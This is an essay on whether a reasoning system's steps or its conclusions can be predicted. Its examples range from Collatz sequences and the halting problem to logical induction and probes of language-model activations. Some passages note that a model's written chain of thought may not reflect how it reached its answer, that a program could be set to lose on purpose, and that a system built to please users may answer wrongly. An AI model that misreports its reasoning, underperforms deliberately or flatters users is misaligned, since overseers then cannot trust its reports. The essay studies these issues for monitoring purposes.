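# Predicting the Steps and Predicting the Conclusion in Machine Reasoning

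## What it means to predict a step and to predict a conclusion

In machine reasoning, a computer program works out new statements from given ones. Programs do this when they solve equations, play chess, prove theorems or answer questions in ordinary language, and they usually need more than one step. A step is a single inference, or a single change of state in a calculation, that takes the program from what it has to the next thing it asserts. The steps from the premises onward form a chain, and the conclusion is the final answer or theorem that the chain is meant to support. A chain of simple steps can lead to a conclusion nobody foresaw, as school arithmetic shows. People deciding whether to believe a conclusion often assume instead that simple steps make the result foreseeable, or that an unforeseen result must come from a strange step.

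### The number 27

Consider a sequence that starts from any positive whole number and repeats one rule, which halves the number if it is even and triples it and adds one if it is odd. From 12 the sequence runs 12, 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is nine steps. It takes ten steps to reach 1 from 26 and eighteen from 28. From 27 it takes 111 steps, climbs as high as 9,232, and first falls below 27 at the 96th step. Very few people could have given these figures beforehand, although a ten-year-old could carry out each step.

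One can estimate how many steps 27 takes to reach 1. Across such sequences, each odd number is on average about three-quarters of the previous odd number, and getting from one to the next takes on average one tripling and two halvings. At that rate, 27 shrinks to 1 in between 11 and 12 rounds, or about 34 steps. This reasoning is respectable, but the estimate is too low by a factor of three, because an average over many starting points doesn't reveal that 27 is unusual. Some steps can also be predicted exactly. Every number of the form 4a + 1 is odd, so it goes to 12a + 4, then to 6a + 2, then to 3a + 1, which is smaller than the start whenever a is at least 1. One therefore knows, without running the sequence, that 29 passes through 22. But 27 has the form 4a + 3, so this shortcut doesn't apply to it. The difficulty with 27 is only the length of the calculation, not anything as deep as the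 halting problem (the proven absence of any general method for telling whether a program will ever stop).

The Collatz conjecture, which Lothar Collatz posed in 1937, is that every starting number reaches 1. Computers have checked every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹ without finding an exception, but nobody has proved the conjecture. In a 1 December post on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested it as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics together, has a partial result from September 2026 with a computer-checked proof. The result is that, beyond some point, at least a fixed share of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. For 27, this formula gives about 34 steps, the same as the rough estimate.

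Predicting a conclusion means naming it, or giving it a probability, before the reasoning finishes. We have to specify the conclusion before asking whether anyone could have predicted it. Anyone who has heard of the computer search for counterexamples to the Collatz conjecture can safely predict that 27 reaches 1, but they couldn't predict from that alone that it takes 111 steps. Testing individual numbers can never prove that all of them reach 1, because there is always another number to try.

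### Four questions about a chain

Someone faced with a chain of reasoning may want to know four things, which ordinary talk of "predictable" or "reliable" machines tends to run together:

- Can an observer say what the next step will be?
- Can an observer say what the conclusion will be?
- Can an observer check a step once it is on the page?
- Can an observer trust the conclusion?

With 27, it is easy to predict the next step but hard to predict how many steps there will be. In other cases the conclusion is predictable even though the steps are not. Suppose a friend secretly chooses a three-digit number whose digits are not all the same. The friend writes the digits in descending and then in ascending order, subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and repeats this with the result, keeping any leading zero. An onlooker cannot name the steps along the way, but can predict from the start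 that the friend will reach 495 and stay there. From 100, for instance, the results are 099, 891, 792, 693, 594 and 495. If x is the largest digit and z the smallest, the first subtraction gives 99 × (x − z) whatever the middle digit, so there are only nine possible results, and a few lines of arithmetic show that all nine lead to 495. This argument covers every possible starting number. Someone who had watched a hundred chains reach 495 without knowing the argument would have only a strong hunch that the next one would too.

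Checking a step is easier than naming it. Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. The same gap exists on a larger scale in research mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a formula he had found with its model Fable that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim that functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. Accomplished mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for almost 90 years, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. Yet confirming a counterexample of this sort takes only routine algebra. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week, was not much impressed, because there are a great many such formulas and going through them is hard for people but not for machines. Even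 if he is right about the search, nobody had previously been able to name the formula it found.

Being able to predict a machine's conclusion is not a reason to believe it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) imagined a machine that only types "0 = 1" repeatedly. Anyone can predict what it will type next, but what it types is false. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that works as designed produces a false statement. He expected any machine that generalised from observations to make errors of conclusion occasionally.

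A deductive argument can also have valid steps and a false conclusion. From the premises that every odd number above 1 is prime and that 9 is an odd number above 1, it follows that 9 is prime. Anyone can check that this inference is valid, but the conclusion is false because 9 is 3 × 3. A chain of reasoning is sound only if its premises are true and every step is valid, and checking the steps does not show that the premises are true. It can also be reasonable to trust a conclusion without checking the steps. A cashier accepts the total on the till without seeing any of the additions because tills have been reliable before.

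### Lovelace and Turing on surprise

The dispute over whether a machine that follows orders can produce anything unforeseen is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. This does not necessarily mean that such a machine could never surprise its owner.

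That reading conflicts with Lovelace's own notes. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, so long as somebody knew the series of operations to go through. People would then know the steps but not the conclusion, and she thought the value of this might be almost incalculable. Her example was the moon's motion. Three astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for the irregularities in its orbit, of which only 101 agreed exactly and 14 differed even in sign. Lovelace attributed most errors in astronomical computation to faulty working, which the engine would eliminate. On the most natural reading, then, she denied that the machine could originate the steps but expected it to supply conclusions that people did not have.

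Turing took Lovelace's remark as an objection to thinking machines, and answered the version in which a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that machines surprised him constantly, largely because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage at one point should equal the voltage at another, then forget he had made the assumption by the time the experiment was over. The reply is disarming but weak, since a more careful person would have been surprised less often.

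Turing's better answer was that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The assumption is useful in many circumstances, but it is false. People who forget this see no merit in working out consequences from data and general principles. The sequence from 27 is a clear counterexample to the assumption. The rule determines every term, yet someone who applies it without error can still be surprised that the sequence peaks at 9,232.

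The same paper describes a case in which the observer does not even know the rule. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Anyone who had the program could have predicted every reply by running it. Whether a step is predictable therefore depends on the machine and on what the observer knows and has time to do.

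### Sutskever's claim about reasoning

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised a modern form of the question in December 2024, when he accepted an award at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. He closed with a forecast about future systems, which Reuters quoted in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024): "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes." According to the transcript in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he thought the results of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had been so predictable because it had mostly reproduced human intuition, the processing a person does in about a tenth of a second. Reasoning, he argued, goes beyond intuition. As evidence, he said that the strongest chess programs are unpredictable to the strongest human players. Reuters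 added the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose 37th move baffled experts in 2016 during a match it won against Lee Sedol.

Both examples concern moves, which are steps, and leave little doubt about the outcome of the game. A grandmaster playing a top chess program cannot say what it will play on move 20 but can say with near certainty who will win. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. The examples therefore support a narrower claim than the slogan does, which is that a weaker observer cannot predict a strong reasoner's steps. Better reasoning could make conclusions either easier or harder to predict. An observer who knows that 17 × 24 is 408 can predict the answer of a pupil who has learnt to multiply more easily than that of a pupil who has not, who might answer anything. Where nobody knows the answer, as with the Jacobian conjecture before July 2026,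 more reasoning may well lead to conclusions that nobody had considered.

Sutskever also distinguished being unpredictable from being unreliable. He expected the same future systems to stop getting confused in the way that the language models of 2024 did. When a questioner asked whether a reasoning system might recognise and correct its own hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact), he called the idea extremely plausible. If he is right, people will become worse at predicting what a system will conclude but will have better reason to believe it. He offered no measurements to support either claim and may be wrong, but his view is coherent because predicting a conclusion is different from trusting it.

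### Reasoning models and proof assistants

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. It computes how probable each possible next piece is, given everything written so far, and then picks one, usually partly at random. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its work at length before it answers, and this written work is called its chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, which Sutskever mentioned in his talk, was an early example. In its chain of thought, a model may try one approach, run into a contradiction, and go back to try another. A second run on the same question may follow different steps and reach the same answer or a different one.

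The procedure for producing the next piece of text is as definite as the rule for 27, apart from chance, but it involves far too much arithmetic for anyone to do by hand. Anyone can read the steps, since they are in ordinary language, but a phrase like "it clearly follows" can hide a gap in the reasoning. The written steps also may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

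A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, where no step can be skipped as obvious. Lean is currently the most important one. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that computer programs would work as intended, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts, and its use soon spread to mathematics. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or a reasoning model wrote it.

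Both kinds of system contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It takes up roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for a person to check line by line. A day after the release, the organisation that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had put the likelihood that it was correct at 98 to 99 per cent, but cautioned that the checkers must establish that the code proved the hypothesis people had in mind. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that it did. Maynard noted that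 no human yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians who accept the theorem today are relying on the checking software and on the match between the formal statement and Riemann's.

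## Working out whether a conclusion can be known before the reasoning is run

The number trick described earlier always ends at 495, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show this before anyone starts. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the sequence that begins at 27. Two theorems show that no single method can give the outcome of every calculation without the work of running it. Particular calculations can still have shortcuts, and where nobody knows one, an observer can still assign sensible probabilities to the result.

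### No program can tell whether every program stops

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that follows the Collatz rule from a given number until it reaches 1 stops if the Collatz conjecture is true of that number. A program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes stops only if one exists. A general method for telling which programs stop would settle questions like these without anyone having to think about numbers.

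Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method. In its usual modern form, the argument begins by supposing that somebody has written one, a program called Halt. Halt takes the text of any program together with an input, always finishes, and always answers correctly either "stops" or "runs forever". The rest goes as follows:

1. Write a new program, Contrary, whose input is the text of some program.
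2. Have Contrary ask Halt what that program would do if it received its own text as input.
3. If Halt answers "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If Halt answers "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
4. Run Contrary on the text of Contrary.

If Halt outputs that Contrary will stop on this input, Contrary loops forever. If Halt outputs that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Halt is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is never wrong, so no such program exists. Running a program on its own text is ordinary; for example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

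The proof rules out a program that handles every case, is never wrong and always finishes. Dropping any one of these requirements makes the task possible. A program that may answer "don't know" can be right about every case it does decide, and programmers use such checkers. A program that may run forever can run the program in question and report if it stops, and one that may be wrong can guess. Contrary is also an unusual program, because it has to contain the predictor it defeats. The proof doesn't show that nobody can know whether a payroll program will stop, or whether the Collatz sequence from a particular number will reach 1.

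The halting problem matters less for evaluating a reasoning model than its fame suggests, because the model has a limit on how much it can write and so always stops. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many. An evaluator would rather know whether the answer can be found before the run finishes.

### No general predictor is much faster than the calculation

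The same argument, with a time limit added, applies to speed. Suppose a predictor can take any program and input and correctly determine, in at most 900,000 steps, whether the program will answer "yes" within a million steps. That would save only a tenth of the work, which seems modest.

We can build a new version of Contrary around the predictor. This version takes the text of a program, uses the predictor to forecast what that program would answer when given its own text, and then gives the opposite answer. Contrary finishes within the million-step limit as long as copying the text and reversing the answer add fewer than 100,000 steps. When Contrary runs on its own text, the predictor is wrong either way. If it forecasts a "yes" within the limit, Contrary answers "no". If it forecasts that there will be no "yes" within the limit, Contrary answers "yes" within the limit.

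The predictor fails because it is fast. One that took more than a million steps would not fail this way, because Contrary would run out of time before it could contradict the prediction. One such predictor is easy to write and always right. It runs the other program, counts the steps and reports what happened.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965, and F. C. Hennie and Stearns sharpened it a year later. Here the limit on steps grows with the length of the input, n, so fixed overhead stops mattering. For any ordinary limit f(n), such as n² or 2ⁿ, there is a yes-or-no question that some program can always settle in about f(n) × log f(n) steps, but that no program can always settle in a number of steps that shrinks to a negligible fraction of f(n) as n grows. The logarithm comes from the extra steps needed to run one program inside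 another while counting its steps. It follows that some questions can be settled by a program in n⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps but not in n⁴⁹⁹⁹.

The word "always" matters here because the theorem concerns the worst cases. A predictor could still be fast and correct about nearly every program that anyone cares to run. Neither theorem rests on an unproved assumption, which is an advantage over the limits that hundreds of studies derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1999. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports a claim that OpenAI disproved that conjecture in October 2026.

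### Shortcuts for particular calculations

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. Pairing them from the two ends (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on) gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, so the total is 5,050. In general, the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. For n = 1,000,000, the formula gives 500,000,500,000 with one addition, one multiplication and one halving, instead of 999,999 additions. This doesn't conflict with the time hierarchy theorem, because the formula is a shortcut only for this family of sums.

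Sometimes a shortcut gives part of the answer. The last digits of the powers of 7 run 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 4, the number 7¹⁰⁰⁰ ends in 1. Its base-10 logarithm is about 845.1, so it has 846 digits. Anyone can work out these two facts on paper in a minute, but finding the 400th digit takes much more arithmetic. Someone who receives a printout of 7¹⁰⁰⁰ that ends in 3 can reject it without knowing what most of the digits should be.

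In each of these cases, somebody noticed a regularity and then proved it. No general procedure finds such regularities. When nobody knows a shortcut for a calculation, there may be none, or nobody may have looked hard enough, and it is often difficult to tell which.

### Coarse predictions of fine detail

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist, proposed that many natural processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method gives their later states faster than carrying out every step. If most complicated systems are like this, scientists may have to simulate them to learn what they will do. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that this assumes scientists want every detail.

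They tested the reply on the simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, holding 0 or 1, that all update together at each step. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight different patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules produce patterns that settle down or repeat. Others produce patterns that look random, and Wolfram conjectured from experiments that most of these rules are irreducible.

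Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and summarised each block with a single coarse value, discarding the rest of the information. They then looked for a new rule that worked on the coarse values alone. For every starting state, running the original automaton and then summarising its final state must give the same result as summarising the starting state and then running the coarse rule. Two starting states with the same summary may go on to differ without limit in their details, as long as those differences never affect the summary.

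Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is rule 146. Under this rule a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are 1, and a 0 becomes 1 only if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. The resulting pattern looks random. They took the cells in threes and recorded a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 before, so solid runs of 1s shrink from both ends. This works because, as one can check by hand, three 1s in a row can arise under rule 146 only from five in a row. A solid run of 101 cells therefore shrinks to a single cell after 50 ticks, whatever surrounds it. An observer can predict this without being able to predict the rest of the row.

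Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 automata. A coarse rule can be almost as complicated as the original, so this does not show that all 240 are predictable. For rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, blocks of six cells have 64 possible states, and one coarse version reduces these to 63. Another coarse version of rule 110 is perfectly predictable but carries almost no information, because it predicts only that the pattern 01010 will never appear after the first tick. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse rules for the other 16 automata and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

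Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proven irreducible, and its only predictable summary is the trivial one. Nobody had proved that rule 146, the more impressive example, is irreducible, so it may have a shortcut anyway. They did construct an irreducible automaton with a useful coarse description. Each cell stores a letter and a digit, with rule 110 updating the letters and rule 128 the digits, and the digits alone are easy to predict. This shows that such a system is possible, but the example is rather contrived because the two halves don't interact. These limitations don't undermine their general point that whether a conclusion is predictable depends on how much of it one asks for.

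### Probabilities for facts nobody has worked out

An observer with no shortcut to even a coarse answer can still assign probabilities to the possible results. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose output might depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking can't reveal how the coin landed, but anyone with enough time can compute the digit, so an observer's opinion about the digit should change through thinking alone. Uncertainty about the digit is an example of logical uncertainty.

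Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about a digit that is already determined but has not yet been computed. Under the theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is even. In standard logic anything implies a true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is even, and an observer who follows the theory must be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. The theory in effect describes a reasoner that has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. Turing thought mathematicians and philosophers were especially prone to assuming that reasoners do this.

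Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the law with a market. Every statement in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price of its share that day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems one after another. Traders are programs that examine the prices so far and place orders. They must be efficient, meaning that the time a trader spends on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

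A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 appears, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, each share it buys is certain to be worth a dollar, so it gains 50 cents every day. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them. The main theorem, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also presents, is that for any process of publishing theorems there is a program that produces such prices.

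Each day the program combines a growing list of traders into one, with a cap on what each can lose, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. Traders' orders have to vary smoothly with the price, because otherwise such prices might not exist. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, some trader could profit at any price. With smooth orders, the price can settle very close to 50 cents.

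*Logical Induction* shows that its market can learn to predict a pattern in the outputs of long calculations before they finish. Take a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general, and whose running time grows enormously with its input. For each input n, running the program would eventually prove the statement that its output is 0, 1 or 2. As n grows, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, however long the program would take to finish. If this failed, a trader could repeatedly buy underpriced statements, wait for the proofs and collect the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might reasonably have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

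Prices are also sensible where there is no pattern to learn. If no efficient method can guess very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays near there until somebody computes the digit. The results for the halting problem are similar. If a program runs forever but nobody can prove it, the price of "this program runs forever" never reaches certainty, but the price of "this program stops within this time limit" eventually falls close to zero for any time limit that can be computed.

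*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only when a proof appeared, its prices would estimate the chance that a statement will be proved. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The prices of a statement and its negation then come to add up to $1, even if neither is ever proved.

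None of this gives a judge a usable tool. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they left the algorithm's running time unspecified. They also proved that no computable formula can give the time a provable statement's price will take to get close to $1, because such a formula could be used to decide which statements are provable. The theorems guarantee nothing about a statement's price on any given day. The price of a provable statement approaches $1 in the long run, but one could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still meet the criterion. The result shows that sensible probabilities for unfinished calculations are possible in principle, but it doesn't show whether the probability someone gives for a particular conclusion is sensible.

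A forecaster's track record can be misleading, even when it is long. The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a long list of statements in which the first depends on one distant digit of π, the next ten all depend on another, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A forecaster who cannot compute the digits should give each statement 50 per cent. If a billion statements in a row then turn out true because one digit happened to be even, the forecaster's record looks very poor, although no efficient method could have done better. A long record can also look excellent by chance when many of the statements depend on the same digit.

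### Naming the winner without naming the moves

Vingean uncertainty, discussed earlier with chess programs, allows a forecast without a formula or a market. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, when Vinge tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, an editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do, but may still be quite sure that the character will get what it wants.

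Chess ratings give an estimate of a game's result before it is played. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 0.5 for equally rated players, about 0.91 for a gap of 400 points, and about 0.99 for a gap of 800. An expected score of 0.91 need not mean 91 wins in 100 games, since 82 wins and 18 draws give the same total.

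The stronger player's moves are much harder to predict than the result. If an observer has a 50% chance of guessing each of those moves correctly, and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing all 40 in a 40-move game is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The same observer can still give the stronger player an expected score of 0.99.

A forecast of the result need not be an average over forecasts of the moves, as Yudkowsky's example of RandomBlue shows. Suppose that an observer plays Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and in each position writes down a probability for each of its possible moves. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast for any single move is the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and could well beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is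 probably a good one, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, and the move probabilities don't include that information.

Yudkowsky argues that Deep Blue's moves must be unpredictable because anyone who could always predict them could play just as well by making those moves. A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could in theory carry out Deep Blue's whole calculation on paper and so predict every move. That is correct, so the principle is about predicting moves with less work than the machine does. The principle also fails in games simple enough for people to play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, no machine can outplay a careful adult, and the adult can often predict its next move.

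The forecast depends on knowing what the player is trying to do. If a friend is driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, the visitor can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival, unless the friend may be running an errand first. In chess, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has set the program to lose on purpose, which a strong program could do almost every time. With an 800-point rating advantage, its expected score drops from 0.99 to about 0.89. A higher rating would hardly help, because the 10 per cent chance keeps the expected score below 0.9 however well the program can play.

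Forecasts also suffer when the observer doesn't know how competent the player is. If an observer thinks a newcomer is equally likely to be 400 points stronger or 400 points weaker than the opponent, the expected score is the average of 0.91 and 0.09, which is 0.5, and knowing that the newcomer wants to win doesn't improve the forecast. A chess rating summarises past games of chess and may not carry over to other tasks. Observers can sometimes predict a little without knowing the final aim. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. People could guess that the cables were there to carry electricity efficiently even if they didn't know what the electricity was for, though this is much less than knowing what the machine will bring about.

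### "It will be right" and "it will be this"

In chess, everyone knows beforehand that success means winning. When a reasoning system answers a question, success means giving the correct answer, which the observer may not know. The observer may then be able to predict that the answer will be right without being able to predict what it will be, though these two forecasts are easy to confuse.

Suppose that the correct answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and that an observer has no idea which. The system has answered 98 per cent of similar problems correctly. Before the run, the observer should be 98 per cent confident that the system will be right, but can consistently give any particular number only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being its answer. An observer can also know a system's answer in advance without expecting it to be right, as with Turing's machine that only types "0 =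 1".

For a yes-or-no question one can work out exactly how the two forecasts are related. Let a be the system's chance of being right, and suppose that it is the same whichever answer is correct. Let p be the observer's own probability that the correct answer is "yes". The system answers "yes" either by being right when the truth is "yes" or by being wrong when the truth is "no". The observer's probability of hearing "yes" is therefore ap + (1 − a)(1 − p). Some values are:

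| Chance that the system is right | Observer 50% sure of "yes" | Observer 70% sure of "yes" | Observer 99% sure of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 62% | 79% |
| 98% | 50% | 69% | 97% |

As the system improves, the observer's forecast of its answer moves towards the observer's own opinion of the truth, and the two are equal when the system is perfect. This makes a better system easier to predict for an observer who already knows the answer, but an observer with no opinion finds its answer just as hard to predict as before and can only become more confident that it will be right.

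On this model, improvement never makes an answer harder to predict, which seems to contradict Sutskever's claim that more reasoning makes a system less predictable. But the model assumes that nobody can foresee the mistakes, and intuitive mistakes are often easy to foresee. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A system that reproduced human intuition would predictably answer 10 cents, while one that worked through the problem would answer 5 cents and surprise anyone who had stopped at their first thought.

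Sutskever's claim is therefore right about the change from a system that makes the same errors as people to one that no longer makes them. People had been using their own mistakes to predict the system's answers, so they can no longer predict what a specific answer will be. They now have reason to expect that the answer will be right, if they have evidence that the system aims at correct answers and usually reaches them.

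### Questions to ask before the run

Suppose someone is about to ask a reasoning system how many prime numbers there are below a million, and will have to decide whether to believe the answer. They should first find out whether a shortcut exists. Mathematicians have methods for counting primes without finding each one, and if the answer matters enough, using one of them would provide an independent check.

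The judge should then ask how much can be known about the answer without computing it. No multiple of 2, 3 or 5 is prime except those three numbers themselves, which leaves 8 candidates in every 30 numbers, so the count can't be much above 267,000. A standard estimate, dividing a million by its natural logarithm, gives about 72,000, and at this size it is usually within about a tenth of the true figure. Writing this range down before the run is useful because people who see the answer first may easily persuade themselves that they expected something like it.

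The judge needs to know what the system's makers designed or trained it to produce, since a system built to please its users may not be built to give the correct count. Its record should come from questions of the same kind and difficulty, and from enough separate ones that a single lucky fact could not explain the score. It also helps to decide beforehand how to interpret a run that reaches its time limit without an answer. Such a run shows that this system did not finish in the time allowed, but it is very little evidence about whether the question has an answer.

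If the system then answers 7,849, the judge can reject the result without reading the steps. The true count is 78,498, but an answer of 78,489 would fit the estimate just as well. To tell the two answers apart, the judge has to rely on the system's record, use another method, or check the work.

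## Forecasting a language model's answer while it is still reasoning

Before a run, a judge has the question, perhaps an estimate of the answer, and the system's track record. Once a reasoning model starts writing, the judge can also read its unfinished chain of thought, and people who run the model on their own machines can inspect the numbers inside it. In 2026, several research teams used this information to predict a model's answer before the model gave it. They could do this for some questions before the model had written any reasoning, but for others only as the model worked out the answer.

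### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model writes by picking one token after another, each a word or part of a word. A setting called the temperature controls how random each pick is. The program raises each possible token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose "so" has a probability of 60 per cent and "but" has 40 per cent. At temperature 1 the program picks them in those proportions, at 0.6 the split is about 66 to 34, and at zero the program always picks the more likely token. Since later tokens depend on earlier ones, picking "but" instead of "so" once can change the rest of the reasoning.

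Even at a temperature of zero, which should make every run identical, runs often differ because computers round numbers. A computer that kept three significant figures would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers. Companies usually process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers for any one request. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, so a rerun may differ only because more people were using the service.

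Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. Both birthplaces are true, so the first difference was only in wording. In a chain of reasoning, though, a small early change can lead to a different answer thousands of tokens later.

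An observer should therefore forecast a distribution over answers. Suppose a model has met the same four-option question 100 times and answered B 80 times, C 15 times and D five times. Before the next run, a sensible forecast gives B about 80 per cent, with a standard error of four points. Part of this uncertainty is due to chance, as with a coin toss, so no amount of thinking would remove it the way calculation would remove uncertainty about a distant digit of π. Halfway through the run, the probability of B may be quite different, because this particular chain may have drifted towards C. The direct way to estimate the new probability is to restart the model many times from the half-written text and count how often each answer results. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, point out that this can take too much computation when the model is very large or the chain very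 long. Researchers have mostly used three methods that need less computation.

### Forced answers, probes and monitors

One method is to interrupt the model and make it answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence:

1. Let the model finish its chain, and save the text.
2. Cut the text at the chosen sentence, and add the marker that normally ends the reasoning.
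3. Add the opening of an answer, such as the words that come just before the option letter.
4. Record what the model writes next, then repeat with one more sentence of reasoning.

They also forced an answer with no reasoning at all. This gives a series of trial answers, such as C, C, B, C, D, D, D. The switch to B is a brief flip, and the last change, to D, comes after the fourth sentence. A model that has learnt to finish its reasoning seldom has to answer partway through, so a forced answer may be worse than what the model had already worked out.

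A probe predicts the model's answer without interrupting its reasoning. It is a simple classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations at some point in each run, and label them with the model's eventual answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a particularly simple version for yes-or-no questions. They separately averaged the activations from runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", then subtracted one average from the other. A new run gets a high score if its activations point in the direction of that difference.

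The usual score for such a probe is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" run above a randomly chosen "no" run. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Boppana and colleagues found that in long chains, probes that read a single token did little better than chance. Their own probe took a weighted average over all the tokens so far, with weights learnt in training.

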